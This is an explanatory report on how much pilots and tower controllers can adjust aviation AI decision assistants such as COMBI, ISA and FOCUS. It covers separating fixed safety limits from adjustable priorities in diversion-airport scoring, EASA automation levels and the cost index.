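# What pilots and tower controllers can change in AI decision tools, and what they cannot

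## The tools, their users and the ways a person can intervene

AI assistants for aviation recommend decisions to pilots and air traffic controllers as they work, and in some designs also carry those decisions out. Developers have built prototypes that find a diversion airport, sequence runway traffic or help a startled pilot recover. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed a range of these systems in *Digital Assistant in Aviation* and noted that they might allow airlines and control centres to work with smaller crews. Designers generally keep a person in charge, but what that person can do to the assistant varies widely.

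Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, asked whether users of three prototypes could explore other courses of action by modifying the AI's parameters, the settings that shape its output. Pilots could not do this with FOCUS, which helps them through a sudden emergency. Flight crews using COMBI, which helps them divert to another airport, could change the goal priorities, or how much weight the AI gives each aim. Tower controllers could not modify the parameters of ISA, which sequences arrivals and departures on a runway.

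That comparison is the best starting point available, but its evidence is thin. The overall entry for the question is "N/TBD" (no, or still to be determined). Kirwan gives a reason for only one of the three answers, the one for FOCUS. The pilot is in an emergency and may follow a different course of action, but does not interact with the assistant about it. All three answers come from design reviews, not trials. Between December 2023 and January 2025, the teams building the tools went through Kirwan's 165 questions, with each team typically spending a full day on them, so the answers describe what the builders had chosen to make. Nobody in those reviews compared a version with adjustable settings against one without them.

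### Three prototypes from one project

All three tools came out of HAIKU, a European research project on how people and AI can work together in aviation. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, of which the EU contributed €5.8 million, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists 15 partners and six use cases. Three of the use cases, on urban drone traffic, airport safety data and the spread of infection indoors at airports, fall outside the subject of this report. According to CORDIS, one of the project's aims was to find the right relationship between human and AI for each application, so HAIKU was not looking for a single rule on adjustable settings to suit every cockpit and tower.

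FOCUS (Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations) detects startle from signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, tracks where the pilot is looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. Its designers intended it for a single-pilot airliner and wanted it to shorten the disruption that startle causes, which usually lasts about 20 seconds.

COMBI proposes up to three airports when, for example, a storm rules out both the destination and the planned alternate. Its search takes less than a minute, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for a two-pilot crew.

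The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) calculates the order in which aircraft will use a single runway and shows it as numbers on the controller's electronic flight strips, the on-screen labels for each aircraft. When conditions change, it proposes a new order, which takes effect after a short period unless the controller objects.

Pilots and controllers tried all three tools in simulators. Five pilots tested FOCUS in the first round and twelve in the second, and twelve pilots took part in the COMBI simulations. None was close to entering service. FOCUS stood at four to five on the nine-step scale that aviation uses for technical maturity.

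### What a captain and a tower controller answer for

International rules give a captain final authority over one aircraft and responsibility for operating it safely, whether or not the captain is handling the controls. They also let the captain deviate from the normal rules when safety makes this absolutely necessary. The captain decides whether to divert, although the first officer shares the work, the airline is concerned about fuel and missed connections, and controllers have to clear the new route.

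A tower controller is responsible for traffic on the runway and in the airspace close around the airport. The controller clears aircraft to land, take off or cross the runway, and has to prevent collisions while keeping traffic orderly and quick. But the crews fly the aircraft, and they can decline an instruction they find unsafe. A crew on final approach can also break off the landing and go around, which immediately disrupts the order the controller had planned.

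This difference in roles may explain the split between COMBI and ISA, although Kirwan gives no reason for it. A crew that changes a priority in COMBI changes the plan for a single flight, for which the captain is already responsible. Changing a parameter in ISA would affect how the tool treats every aircraft in the queue, across several airlines, and the change could still be in force when the next controller takes over.

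In both workplaces, people remain responsible, not the software. Kirwan describes the legal bind this creates. If an operator (here, the pilot or controller using the tool) follows faulty advice and an accident results, a court may ask why they failed to recognise the fault. If they reject the advice and an accident results, the court will ask why they rejected it. Operators can face either question even if they cannot change the assistant's goals.

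### Where the tools fall on EASA's scale

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and issues guidance on AI in aviation. In a March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, EASA sorts AI systems by who decides, who acts, and how far the human user can intervene.

| Level | Division of work | Example | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system collects, sorts or predicts information; the person decides and acts | A prediction added to a display | Full |
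| 1B | The system supports a choice between options; the person chooses and acts | A suggested radio frequency | Full |
| 2A | The system carries out actions, and may make decisions, under the person's direction; the person can check and stop each one | Setting up the aircraft for landing | Full |
| 2B | The system makes and carries out some decisions under supervision; the two can reallocate tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot | Partial |
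| 3A | The system decides and acts; the person steps in when an alert shows that safety requires it | One operator overseeing a fleet of drones | Limited |
| 3B | The system decides and acts with no person involved | None given | None |

EASA is still extending the scale. The March 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. A proposed new issue, on which EASA (2026) took comments until August, adds Level 3. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for automation that gathers and analyses information without a direct user or any link to a decision.

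Kirwan places ISA at 2A because the controller can veto its proposals, but only within a set time, after which they take effect. On an older ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Kirwan reproduces, this is one step more automated than a computer that acts only with a person's approval. EASA's description of 2A requires that the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. A controller with a quiet runway can do that, but it is less obvious that one with six aircraft calling can do it before the time runs out. The length of the veto period therefore matters more to the classification than the label suggests.

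COMBI is harder to classify. Kirwan rates it 2A/2B because there is "a degree of negotiation" between pilots and assistant. EASA's test suggests a lower level, because a system that shows the user a subset of the alternatives and leaves both the choice and the action to the user remains at 1B. Choosing one of three proposed airports fits that description well. COMBI would reach 2B only if the negotiation involved the assistant taking over some decisions, with the crew and the tool reallocating tasks between them during the flight.

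Kirwan does not assign FOCUS a level. The tool changes what the pilot notices and leaves every control input to the pilot, which matches 1A. However, it bases its cues on the standard procedure for the emergency, so one could argue that it also supports the pilot's choice of what to do next, which would make it 1B. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level.

EASA's authority scale does not determine which settings a user may change, so someone designing a settings page needs a different list. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval, and a person can have that ability without any access to the assistant's aims. ISA's controllers have full authority on this scale but no parameters to adjust. COMBI's pilots can change the tool's priorities, even though they have only partial authority if the tool does belong at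 2B.

### From asking why to switching off

The forms of intervention below run from the weakest to the strongest, judged by how much of the assistant's influence the operator can displace.

1. Asking for an explanation leaves the output as it was, though it may lead to one of the stronger steps. COMBI can show the crew which factors it put first. ISA gives a single line, which is usually enough, and FOCUS puts a summary on a display beside the captain that pilots in the simulations had little time to read.

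2. Choosing among options gives the operator a real decision, within a list that the assistant drew up. A COMBI crew can pick any of the airports on offer. It cannot pick from that list an airport that the assistant left out.

3. Rejecting an option means declining the proposal without necessarily having a better one. COMBI's crew can ignore its advice altogether and the FOCUS pilot can look elsewhere. ISA's controller has to object in time.

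4. Replacing the option by hand puts the operator's own solution in its place. A crew can work out its own diversion, and a tower controller steps in when an aircraft goes around or fails to leave the runway. This takes practice, and controllers told the researchers that they would use ISA only some of the time, partly to keep their skills from fading.

5. Changing goal priorities makes the assistant look for something different. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, a paper on a cockpit assistant for the same rerouting task, gives three goals that a pilot can express: sparing the crew's mental capacity, passenger comfort, and the airline's profit.

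6. Changing safety limits goes further. A safety limit is a condition that every option must meet, such as minimum fuel at landing, so loosening one admits options that no change of priorities could have produced. Kirwan reports no case in which an operator of these tools could do this.

7. Switching the assistant off removes its influence for as long as it stays off. The FOCUS pilot can do so at any time and so can the ISA controller. For COMBI, Kirwan mentions only that the crew may ignore it.

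The interventions on this list differ in kind as well as strength. Rejecting an option, replacing it and switching the tool off are overrides. The operator discards the output or takes back the task, but the tool's objectives stay the same. Changing priorities or limits is steering, because the tool then works towards a different objective and produces different options. The off switch is the strongest intervention on the list, but it gives the operator no way to get a better answer from the tool.

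Operators also have to notice that something is wrong before they can override a tool. Kirwan reports that pilots in the simulations did notice incorrect output, which usually came from errors in the assistant's database. An experienced pilot may already know that a database entry is wrong, such as a runway that is too short, but a poor trade-off between two acceptable options is much harder to spot. Nobody had taught the participants how to recognise an assistant that was behaving abnormally.

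ISA is an example of how much the two powers can differ. In one of Kirwan's illustrations, a British Airways flight approaches faster than expected, leaving too small a gap for a KLM flight to take off as planned. ISA moves the arrival ahead of the departure and gives the controller the reason. The controller has full power to override ISA, and can veto the change, deal with the two aircraft directly, or turn ISA off.

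If the taxiway is filling up, the controller may want departures to go first, wherever that is safe, for the next half hour. ISA has no setting for this. The controller can veto the new order, but the next calculation will use the same aims as the last one, and each unwelcome proposal will need its own veto before the time runs out. Controllers said they would probably turn to ISA when their workload was high, which is when repeated vetoes would burden them most. They could avoid the vetoes by switching ISA off, but they would also lose its help.

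A setting that favoured departures would let the controller deal with the whole half hour in one action. A mistaken veto spoils only one proposal, but if the controller forgot to reset this setting, it would keep holding arrivals back after the taxiway had cleared, and the controller might mistake each new sequence for ISA's normal output.

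## Separating fixed safety limits from adjustable priorities

A tower controller could safely use a setting that favoured departures only if it could not also reduce the required gap between two aircraft. Similarly, a flight crew may have good reason to put passenger comfort first, but that choice should never add an airport to the assistant's options if the aircraft would reach it with too little fuel. A designer therefore has to start by listing every setting that affects the assistant's output and marking each one as a safety limit, a priority, an input or a time buffer.

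One way to sort a tool's values is to ask what could show that each one is wrong. Fuel on board is an input, a fact the tool needs, and a gauge can show that the figure is wrong. Minimum fuel at landing is a safety limit, because a rule sets its correct value. The weight given to passenger comfort is a priority. Nothing in the aircraft or the manuals can show that 60% is wrong on a particular evening, so the person responsible for the flight can reasonably choose it. A time buffer is an allowance for wrong predictions, such as enough fuel to fly ten minutes longer than forecast. Its size is a matter of judgement, but cutting it moves the aircraft closer to a limit.

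A list for a diversion assistant might begin like this:

| Setting | Kind | What a change does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fuel at landing | Safety limit | Admits or removes airports |
| Maximum crosswind | Safety limit | Admits or removes airports |
| Weight on passenger comfort | Priority | Reorders the airports that remain |
| Fuel on board | Input | Corrects every fuel prediction |
| Failed aircraft system | Input | Can tighten a safety limit |
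| Extra minutes of flying time | Time buffer | Makes the fuel check stricter or looser |

Some quantities need two rows, one as a limit and one as a priority. Fuel at landing has a legal minimum, but crews also like to have more than that. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz) tested a tool from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that used such quantities both ways. Pilots could filter airports by fuel on arrival, crosswind, distance and runway left after stopping. The software also ranked airports by those four quantities and forecast storm clouds, all weighted equally. The code has to keep the two roles separate. A pilot can safely ask for more fuel than the rules require, but setting the filter below the legal minimum must not add airports that fail to meet it.

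Limits can also change with the inputs. In one scenario that Paul and colleagues gave their 14 pilots, a jammed rudder cut the maximum crosswind for landing to 15 knots. A crew that selected the wrong failure as an input would get a list filtered by the wrong crosswind limit, even if the limit itself were locked.

### Filter first, then weigh

Once the designer has sorted the settings, the calculation takes two steps. The first removes every airport that breaks a limit. If *g*ⱼ(*x*) is the margin by which airport *x* meets limit *j*, and a negative margin means a breach, the airports that remain are

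*F* = { *x* : *g*ⱼ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every limit *j* }

The second step gives each of them a total:

*S*(*x*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*x*)

Here *s*ᵢ(*x*) is the airport's score on aim *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is the weight on that aim. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The assistant recommends the airport in *F* with the highest total, *S*. An operator who changes the weights changes *S* but not *F*, so no choice of weights can bring back an airport that the filter removed.

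Suppose an aircraft could fly to any of three invented airports, but flying to one of them would leave it with too little fuel. The first total gives comfort a weight of 0.6 and each of the other aims 0.2. The second gives the 0.6 to profitability instead.

| Airport | Passenger comfort | Profitability | Crew ease | Enough fuel? | Total, comfort first | Total, profitability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
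| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No | Removed | Removed |

A beats B when comfort has the highest weight, with a total of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.72, but B wins when profitability has the highest weight. The safety limit excludes C both times, although C would otherwise have won with 0.82 under either set of weights. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes how COMBI's screen also separates safety from the adjustable priorities, showing it as a grey bar fixed at 100%.

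Strict ranking is an alternative to the weighted sum. The operator puts the aims in order without assigning weights, and a lower aim matters only when two airports tie on all the aims above it. With comfort first, A beats B by 0.9 to 0.5, and the other scores don't affect the result. An order is easier to state than a set of weights and to explain afterwards.

But decimal scores rarely tie. Suppose a fourth airport, D, has enough fuel and scores 0.89 on comfort and 0.9 on both other aims. Strict ranking still picks A because it scores 0.01 higher on comfort, while the weighted sum picks D by 0.894 to 0.72. A designer could treat scores within 0.05 of each other as ties, but this can produce a circular ranking. If three airports score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, the first beats the third, but the second ties with both, and the lower aims could then place the third above the second and the second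 above the first. Rounding every score into fixed bands avoids this, but a tiny difference in score can then put two airports in different bands.

De Montlaur, Kuljanin and colleagues (2020), in *D2.1 Trade-off report on multi criteria decision making techniques*, chose strict ranking for part of Pilot3, a project to build software that proposes changes to a flight's route, height or speed. Cost ranks first and punctuality, defined as arriving no more than 15 minutes late, ranks second. If the cheapest solution would make the flight more than 15 minutes late, the software runs again with punctuality as a requirement and looks for the cheapest solution that meets it. The crew can then see what arriving on time would cost.

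The Pilot3 plan also lets pilots dismiss proposals, add constraints and run the search again. Adding a constraint is much safer than loosening one because it can only remove options, so the worst result is an empty list.

### What happens when safety is just another score

Suppose the designer of the three-airport tool had left out the filter and made safety a fourth score, with a weight of 0.1. A and B score 1 on safety, and C scores 0.6 because the aircraft cannot reach it with enough fuel. The comfort-first weights are multiplied by 0.9 so that all the weights still sum to 1. A then gets 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.748, and C gets 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.798, so the tool recommends C despite the fuel shortfall.

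A heavier weight on safety would fix this case, because A beats C once the weight passes 0.2. However, the weight needed depends on all the other settings. With a weight of 0.25 and comfort as the main priority, A beats C by 0.79 to 0.765. If the crew then makes crew ease the main priority, C wins with 0.795 and B comes second with 0.73. The crew only wanted an easier approach and landing, but has unknowingly loosened the fuel requirement. Ruling out a smaller shortfall would take an even heavier weight. If C scored 0.9 on safety, the weight would have to exceed 0.5 even with comfort as the main priority.

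In *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, a thesis on choosing a diversion airport, Djartov (2025) came to a similar view after finding a weighted sum too inflexible. Djartov treated safety factors as constraints and the rest as goals, and advises against weights except as a last resort because they are hard to derive and even harder to justify.

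The thesis adds a refinement, which is to give a limit two thresholds. In its worked example the hard threshold for crosswind is 38 knots, and a soft threshold at 10 knots marks where pilots need to pay more attention. An airport's score, where lower is better, adds up three terms:

Score = scaled threshold breaches + number of hard limits broken + scaled preference penalties

Each scaled term runs from 0 to 1. The winning airport breaches the soft thresholds for visibility, cloud, crosswind and fuel, and scores 0.985. An airport with no breaches scores 1.000 but comes second because it is further from both the aircraft and the original destination. Djartov accepts this result, reasoning that soft breaches are safe enough to trade against operational aims. An airline that disagreed would have to move its soft thresholds or make some of them hard.

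The thesis gives the third airport a score of 5.0 for breaking four hard limits, but by its figures the airport breaks five and should score 6.0. This error does not change the ranking, but a flaw in the formula could. The two scaled terms can total as much as 2, while each broken limit adds only 1. An airport that breaks no hard limit can therefore score 2 and rank below one whose runway is too short, which scores 1.25. This contradicts Djartov's statement that the structure guarantees a worse rank to options that break constraints. A penalty above 2 for each broken limit would fix the flaw.

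Removing the unsafe airports first would also close this gap, and it would fix a less obvious fault. The scaling compares each airport with the best and worst on the list, so an unsafe airport can affect the order of the usable ones. In Djartov's example, the two usable airports rank differently when the unsafe one is included, but if it is deleted and the scores are recalculated, they tie at exactly 1.000.

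Djartov uses the formula to label invented scenarios, then trains a model on them that can rank airports almost instantly. A trained model only approximates its labels. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compared three models on scenarios derived from pilots' rankings, and the best picked the labelled airport 86% of the time. The other 14% of its choices were not necessarily unsafe, but the models treated fuel remaining and landing margin as ordinary factors alongside distance and wind, so neither was a binding limit. Ordinary code outside the model has to check any limit that must always hold.

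### The cost index, a priority already in the cockpit

Airliners have carried an adjustable priority for decades. Pilots enter a number called the cost index into the flight management computer, which uses it to choose speeds for the climb, cruise and descent. Roberson (2007), in *Fuel Conservation Strategies*, an article for Boeing's customers, defines it as

Cost index = time cost (dollars per hour) ÷ fuel cost (cents per pound)

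If an hour of flying costs an airline $1,080, excluding fuel, and fuel costs 54 cents a pound, the index is 20. In these units, each point is worth 100 pounds of fuel per hour saved, so at 20 the computer will have the aircraft burn up to 2,000 extra pounds to save an hour. Airbus's brochure on the index says the computer minimizes direct operating cost, which does not always mean using the least fuel.

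The cost index has less effect on speed than its range suggests. On a typical Boeing 757 flight in Roberson's article, an index of 0 gives a cruise speed of Mach 0.778, an index of 70 gives Mach 0.794, and the maximum of 9999 gives Mach 0.847. Small changes can still save a lot of money. One airline found that lowering the index on its 737-700s from 45 to 12 would add three minutes to a 1,000-mile trip and save about $1.8 million to $2 million a year.

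The pilot can set the cost index, a priority, freely within its range, but the computer keeps the aircraft within its speed limits however high the index is. For the 737 models that Roberson covers, the maximum operating speed at lower altitudes is 340 knots, and the computer limits its own targets in the descent to 330 knots to leave a margin. The pilot can deliberately remove that margin by entering 340, but cannot change the 340-knot limit.

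In practice the airline usually chooses the number. Roberson describes crews entering a number that the company has calculated. Jeppesen's *Flight Deck in Focus* (2026) reports that in most operations the flight plan gives one fixed number for the whole fleet, which the crew enters and does not change during the flight. Jeppesen sells a tool that calculates the number for each aircraft, so it has an interest in making the usual practice look crude, but its description matches Roberson's.

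Crews sometimes depart from their airline's usual cost index. According to the reference article *Cost Index*, one airline generally uses about 9 on the Airbus A320, but a crew running late may use 50 or more, which raises the cruise speed from about Mach 0.76 to 0.79. De Montlaur and colleagues point out that dispatchers may also tell a crew which index to select. A pilot who can physically change a setting therefore may not be the one who decides its value, so the designer's list needs to record who supplies the default and who may depart from it.

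A single weight such as the cost index also leaves out much of what airlines care about. De Montlaur and colleagues call the index a proxy for those concerns, which include missed connections and delays to later flights. A ten-minute delay may cost almost nothing on one flight and strand a group of connecting passengers on another, but a fixed price per hour assigns the same cost to both delays.

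### Priorities that change with the event

The best order of priorities depends on why the aircraft is diverting. *Compact Preference Representation for Pilot Decision Recommendation* (Bernard, Méré and Nicolas, 2022) expresses such orders as rules that a computer can apply and a pilot can read. If a passenger is sick, for example, the rules always rank a safe diversion above one with degraded safety. Among equally safe airports, they put one with medical services first, provided the flight there is not much longer. If no reachable airport has medical services, they prefer the shortest time to the nearest hospital.

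When the destination airport closes, once safety is assured, the choice of a new airport also depends on commercial aims, including whether the airline has ground staff there, what services passengers will find, and how much the diversion disrupts the schedule. As soon as safety margins are degraded, as in an engine fire, flight time becomes the most important criterion, and the tool may have to propose the least bad of several degraded solutions.

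Whether flight time is a safety matter depends on why the flight is diverting. After an airport closure, twenty extra minutes in the air mostly affect cost and convenience, so a crew can accept them to reach an airport with better facilities. During a fire, the extra time is itself dangerous. A designer who classified flight time as an adjustable priority with closures in mind would have to reconsider that classification for fires and decide whether the crew can still lower its weight.

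*Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes four modes in DLR's diversion assistant, each of which weights the factors in choosing an airport differently. The general mode weights them fairly evenly. The medical mode gives more weight to flight time, weather and access to a hospital. The technical mode favours suitable approach procedures and a short flight, and checks for maintenance at the airport. The mode for landing as soon as possible puts most weight on the weather at landing, the remaining flight time and the available approaches. The crew selects the mode, sees which factors it favours and can change their priority. In every mode, the tool suggests only airports within the limits set by the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline, unless no airport meets them.

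The mode selector is an input that tells the tool what has happened, but it also resets the priorities. For now, the crew sets it by hand. Niermann and colleagues plan to let the aircraft trigger it when a system fails, which would save a busy crew a step. An automatic change would also replace any priorities the crew had already set, so the screen would need to show the change.

The modes came out of workshops with professional pilots and rest mainly on expert judgement. In the survey behind Quintero Guzman and colleagues' models, 46 pilots were asked to rank three airports in each of twelve scenarios, but they were not told why the flights were diverting. The results therefore cannot show whether pilots would rank the airports differently for a fire or a closed runway. A survey that kept the airports the same and varied only the reason for diverting would test this directly.

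### When no airport meets every limit

If every reachable airport breaks a limit, a strict filter leaves *F* empty, and the crew gets a blank list when it most needs help.

A Ryanair flight from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick came close to this position during Storm Amy. *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) reports the UK air accident investigators' findings, and Centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo* gives the sequence in more detail. Windshear, a sudden change in the wind, forced the crew to abandon two approaches at Prestwick. Manchester, their preferred alternate, refused them, and a windshear warning ended a third approach at Edinburgh. About 2,100 kg of fuel remained. The crew thought they could reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kg left, but the aircraft's computer predicted 300 kg. They declared a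 fuel emergency, flew to Manchester and landed with 363 kg. Their final reserve, the 30 minutes of fuel that should remain at landing, was 1,101 kg.

A filter with that reserve as a limit would have removed Manchester on either prediction. Edinburgh might have passed the fuel check, since 2,100 kg would probably have covered one more approach. But the captain judged another attempt there riskier, because a further windshear warning could have left the aircraft without enough fuel to go anywhere else. The captain had to choose between an almost certain breach of the reserve and a smaller chance of something much worse. A list of pass-or-fail limits cannot represent that choice. The tool would have to estimate how likely each landing was to succeed and show what would be left if it failed.

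The crew did not consider Newcastle, which was nearer than Manchester. The investigators linked this to workload and stress, and noted that the choice of Manchester before take-off may have influenced the crew. Even without a perfect ranking, a tool could help by continuously displaying every reachable airport with its predicted fuel and weather.

Niermann and colleagues built a fallback for when no airport is within limits. Their assistant suggests the airports with the lowest risk, warns the crew that the limits have been exceeded and lets them choose which limit to exceed. The filter still applies in normal use, and the decision stays with the captain, whose emergency authority already covers it. The fallback also differs from an adjustable limit, as long as the crew's choice applies to only one landing and doesn't change the stored value.

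Ranking the unsafe airports by risk means comparing quantities that have no common unit, such as 800 kg of missing fuel and 5 knots of excess crosswind, which the filter was there to avoid. Someone has to choose a formula for the comparison, and a crew under stress cannot check it if it is hidden. It would be safer for the tool to show each breach in its own units next to the airport's name. The consequences of exceeding a limit also vary. An aircraft that lands with half its reserve fuel still has its engines running, but one that needs 50 metres more runway than it has will probably run off the end.

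Better inputs might have kept the Ryanair crew out of this position. Under its own procedures, Manchester should have accepted the diversion if it had room, and the refusal apparently resulted from a communication breakdown on the ground. A Boeing 787 flying from Cancun to Manchester in 2023 had met similar trouble, according to *B788, en-route, northern UK, 2023*. East Midlands could not take it, windshear forced it to abandon its first approach at Birmingham, and it landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, more than 650 kg below its final reserve. If a diversion assistant checked whether each airport would accept the flight while the aircraft still had fuel to spare, the crew would have more time to question a refusal or go elsewhere.

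## Letting the flight crew set priorities for a diversion

COMBI is meant for crews that still have the time and fuel to compare airports. Several airports may be safe to use, and the crew has to decide which of them best suits the passengers, the airline and the pilots. Two competent captains could disagree about that without either being wrong, so it is reasonable to let the crew set the priorities.

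COMBI stands for *communication bidirectionnelle*, French for two-way communication, and the idea comes from combat aircraft. *EDA Defence Innovation Prize awarded to COMBI*, an article by Thales, which developed COMBI, lists survivability, endurance and unpredictability among the aims that a military pilot might favour at different points in a mission. The civil version treats safety as a fixed condition, so an airline pilot ranks only three aims: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", meaning how much of the crew's mental capacity the plan leaves free.

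Thales calls these aims operational intentions. In *Enhanced dialog for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Diaz-Pineda, Gatti and colleagues (2021) argue that pilots already have such intentions but must translate them into separate settings for each system, such as the speed to fly. They want pilots to state the aim and let the software choose the settings.

Setting the cost index is an example of the work COMBI is meant to remove. Without COMBI, a crew that wants to save money has to know whether to enter 12 or 45. With it, the crew puts profitability first and the software looks for a plan that scores well on it. But the crew then depends on how the developers defined profitability. A missed connection could count against profitability, because the airline pays for hotels and new tickets, or against passenger comfort, because people spend the night in a terminal. A pilot who assumes the wrong definition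 may get a plan that serves an aim they didn't intend.

### From the storm to the flight plan

The process below combines the descriptions in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* and in Kirwan.

1. A storm or a closure rules out the destination, and perhaps the planned alternate too. COMBI starts by itself in such circumstances.

2. The software draws on details of all European airports, current weather, the aircraft's characteristics, its altitude and remaining fuel, and the passenger list. It also takes account of whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract at an airport and how easily passengers could travel on from there.

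3. The pilot ranks the three aims on a triangle. In the developers' example, the pilot selects passenger comfort. Profitability comes second because it lies on the same side of the triangle, and cognitive comfort comes last.

4. COMBI shows the options on a map, with the weather, arrival time and fuel at the destination. Each option has a score for each aim, next to the grey safety bar fixed at 100%.

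5. A crew that wants to know more can open a further layer of explanation, which shows how the route and the airport contribute to the scores.

6. Once the crew has chosen, it can ask COMBI to load the new flight plan into the flight management computer.

Two of these steps could mislead a busy pilot. Every corner of a triangle shares a side with both of the others, so the order of the second and third aims depends on the exact point the pilot selects. Writing the resulting order beside the triangle would remove the doubt.

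The safety bar has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how much spare fuel the aircraft will have. It reads 100% if the aircraft will arrive in working order, with a safe crew and at least the legal minimum of fuel, and can land safely at the new airport. An airport the aircraft would reach with one minute of fuel above the minimum therefore gets the same full bar as one it would reach with an hour to spare. The crew has to find that difference in the fuel figure, which they have little reason to check when the bar is full.

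### One ranking, different options

The developers designed three versions of the assistant, for EASA's Levels 1B, 2A and 2B. They treated the pilots and the software as one system so that they could compare ways of dividing the work before settling on a design (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024, *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*).

The 1B version proposes three routes, all chosen to best meet the pilot's top aim. 2A proposes a single route when the threat is minor and otherwise works like 1B. 2B proposes two routes that give more weight to the pilot's other two aims. One, called "least negative impact", splits the loss as evenly as possible between those two aims. The other, "best compromise", balances the loss on those aims against the gain on the top one.

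An invented case shows how far the results can differ. Suppose the pilot puts passenger comfort first, and a neutral plan would score 60 out of 100 on every aim. Four safe routes are available. The table shows gains and losses relative to the neutral plan.

| Route | Comfort | Profitability | Cognitive comfort | Gain on comfort | Losses on the other two | Versions that show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
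| North | 95 | 30 | 55 | 35 | 30 and 5 | 1B, 2A |
| East | 90 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 and 10 | 1B |
| South | 85 | 45 | 45 | 25 | 15 and 15 | 1B, 2B (least negative impact) |
| West | 80 | 55 | 57 | 20 | 5 and 3 | 2B (best compromise) |

West is the best compromise if that means the largest gain after subtracting both losses. It scores 12 points, while North and East score zero and South scores minus 5. The 1B version leaves West out because three other routes score higher on comfort. Many crews would probably have liked to see it, since it scores 15 points lower than North on comfort but 25 points higher on profitability.

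The label "least negative impact" is also a problem, because a pilot would expect it to mean the smallest loss. Taken literally, the rule picks South because its losses are equal, even though West loses less on both aims. Picking the route whose larger loss is smallest would match the label better, but West would then win under both rules here, and the tool would need another route to fill the second place.

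As the developers describe them, none of the three versions uses the order of the second and third aims. Versions 1B and 2A maximize the top aim, and the two rules in 2B treat the remaining aims alike. A pilot who ranks profitability above cognitive comfort would reasonably expect that choice to affect the result.

In every version, the crew decides whether to take a route and asks for it to be loaded. Although the versions are labeled with three different EASA levels, they differ mainly in how many options the crew sees and how the software picks them, and much less in who has authority, so comparing them mainly tests ways of selecting and presenting options.

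### What six pilots made of the mock-up

The developers made that comparison with six airline pilots, who averaged about 9,000 flying hours. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* calls the method a cognitive walkthrough. The pilots thought aloud as they worked through an interactive mock-up, and researchers noted where they hesitated or went wrong. The flight ran from Marseille to Munich under four sets of weather, one for each season. Every pilot tried all three versions and answered questions after each.

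The pilots preferred 1B, although the researchers had expected 2A to improve on 1B and 2B to improve on 2A. Compared with being alone in the cockpit, the pilots rated 1B the most useful, followed by 2B and then 2A, and all three scored above 5 out of 10. On a standard usability questionnaire, 1B and 2A scored higher than 2B, and 1B had a slight lead for information quality. In interviews, pilots said they liked having several options. With six participants, the researchers reported only trends, and the order of the three versions could easily change in a larger group.

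The pilots averaged 2.75 out of 5 on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, with no clear change after they used the assistant. The researchers describe this score as average in one place and already good in another. Since the questionnaire measures a general attitude, it would probably have missed a change in how much the pilots trusted COMBI itself.

Pilots decided faster with 2A, often because they had fewer routes to compare. The researchers suspect that some accepted the single route because it was there, even if it was not the best one for them. Pilots took longer with 1B and 2B, which gave them a chance to compare the options properly, but they had plenty of time in this exercise. A crew low on fuel might do better with one good route if it has no time to compare three.

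A pilot can accept a poor route in 20 seconds, so the speed of the decision is not enough to evaluate a diversion tool. Researchers would also have to judge the chosen airport and ask the pilot afterwards what the alternatives were.

The pilots understood passenger comfort and profitability well but found it harder to tell what "pilot cognitive comfort" meant. The researchers recommend training on the model behind each aim, which would help but cannot make up for a vague definition. Cognitive comfort could mean a simple approach, a familiar airport, little rerouting around weather or few radio calls, and the best airport may differ depending on which is meant. A label such as "easiest approach and landing" would be narrower and easier to check.

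The walkthrough did not compare an assistant with the triangle to one without it. The pilots thought that managing a flight through intentions was useful, but their opinion does not show that ranking the aims helped them choose better airports.

### The later simulations and the minutes saved

Twelve pilots then used COMBI in a cockpit simulator. Kirwan gives impressions from these sessions but no measurements of how often crews changed the ranking or whether doing so affected their choice of airport. The touchscreen suited the task, and the explanations helped when pilots did not know the airports on offer. Kirwan thinks the display could also remind crews of a factor they had forgotten.

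The pilots did not over-trust the assistant, but they knew it was a prototype. Many of those who tried HAIKU's tools said one serious mistake would destroy their trust for good and they would stop using the tool. Pilots in the COMBI sessions also wanted specialized training before working with such a tool.

The clearest benefit is the time saved. COMBI takes less than a minute for a search that takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes, but COMBI's figure doesn't include the time the crew still needs to read the options, discuss them and agree on one. Kirwan estimates that the tool saves at least 10 minutes, and considerable work for the pilot who is not flying. By that estimate, the whole decision would take the crew at most two to five minutes.

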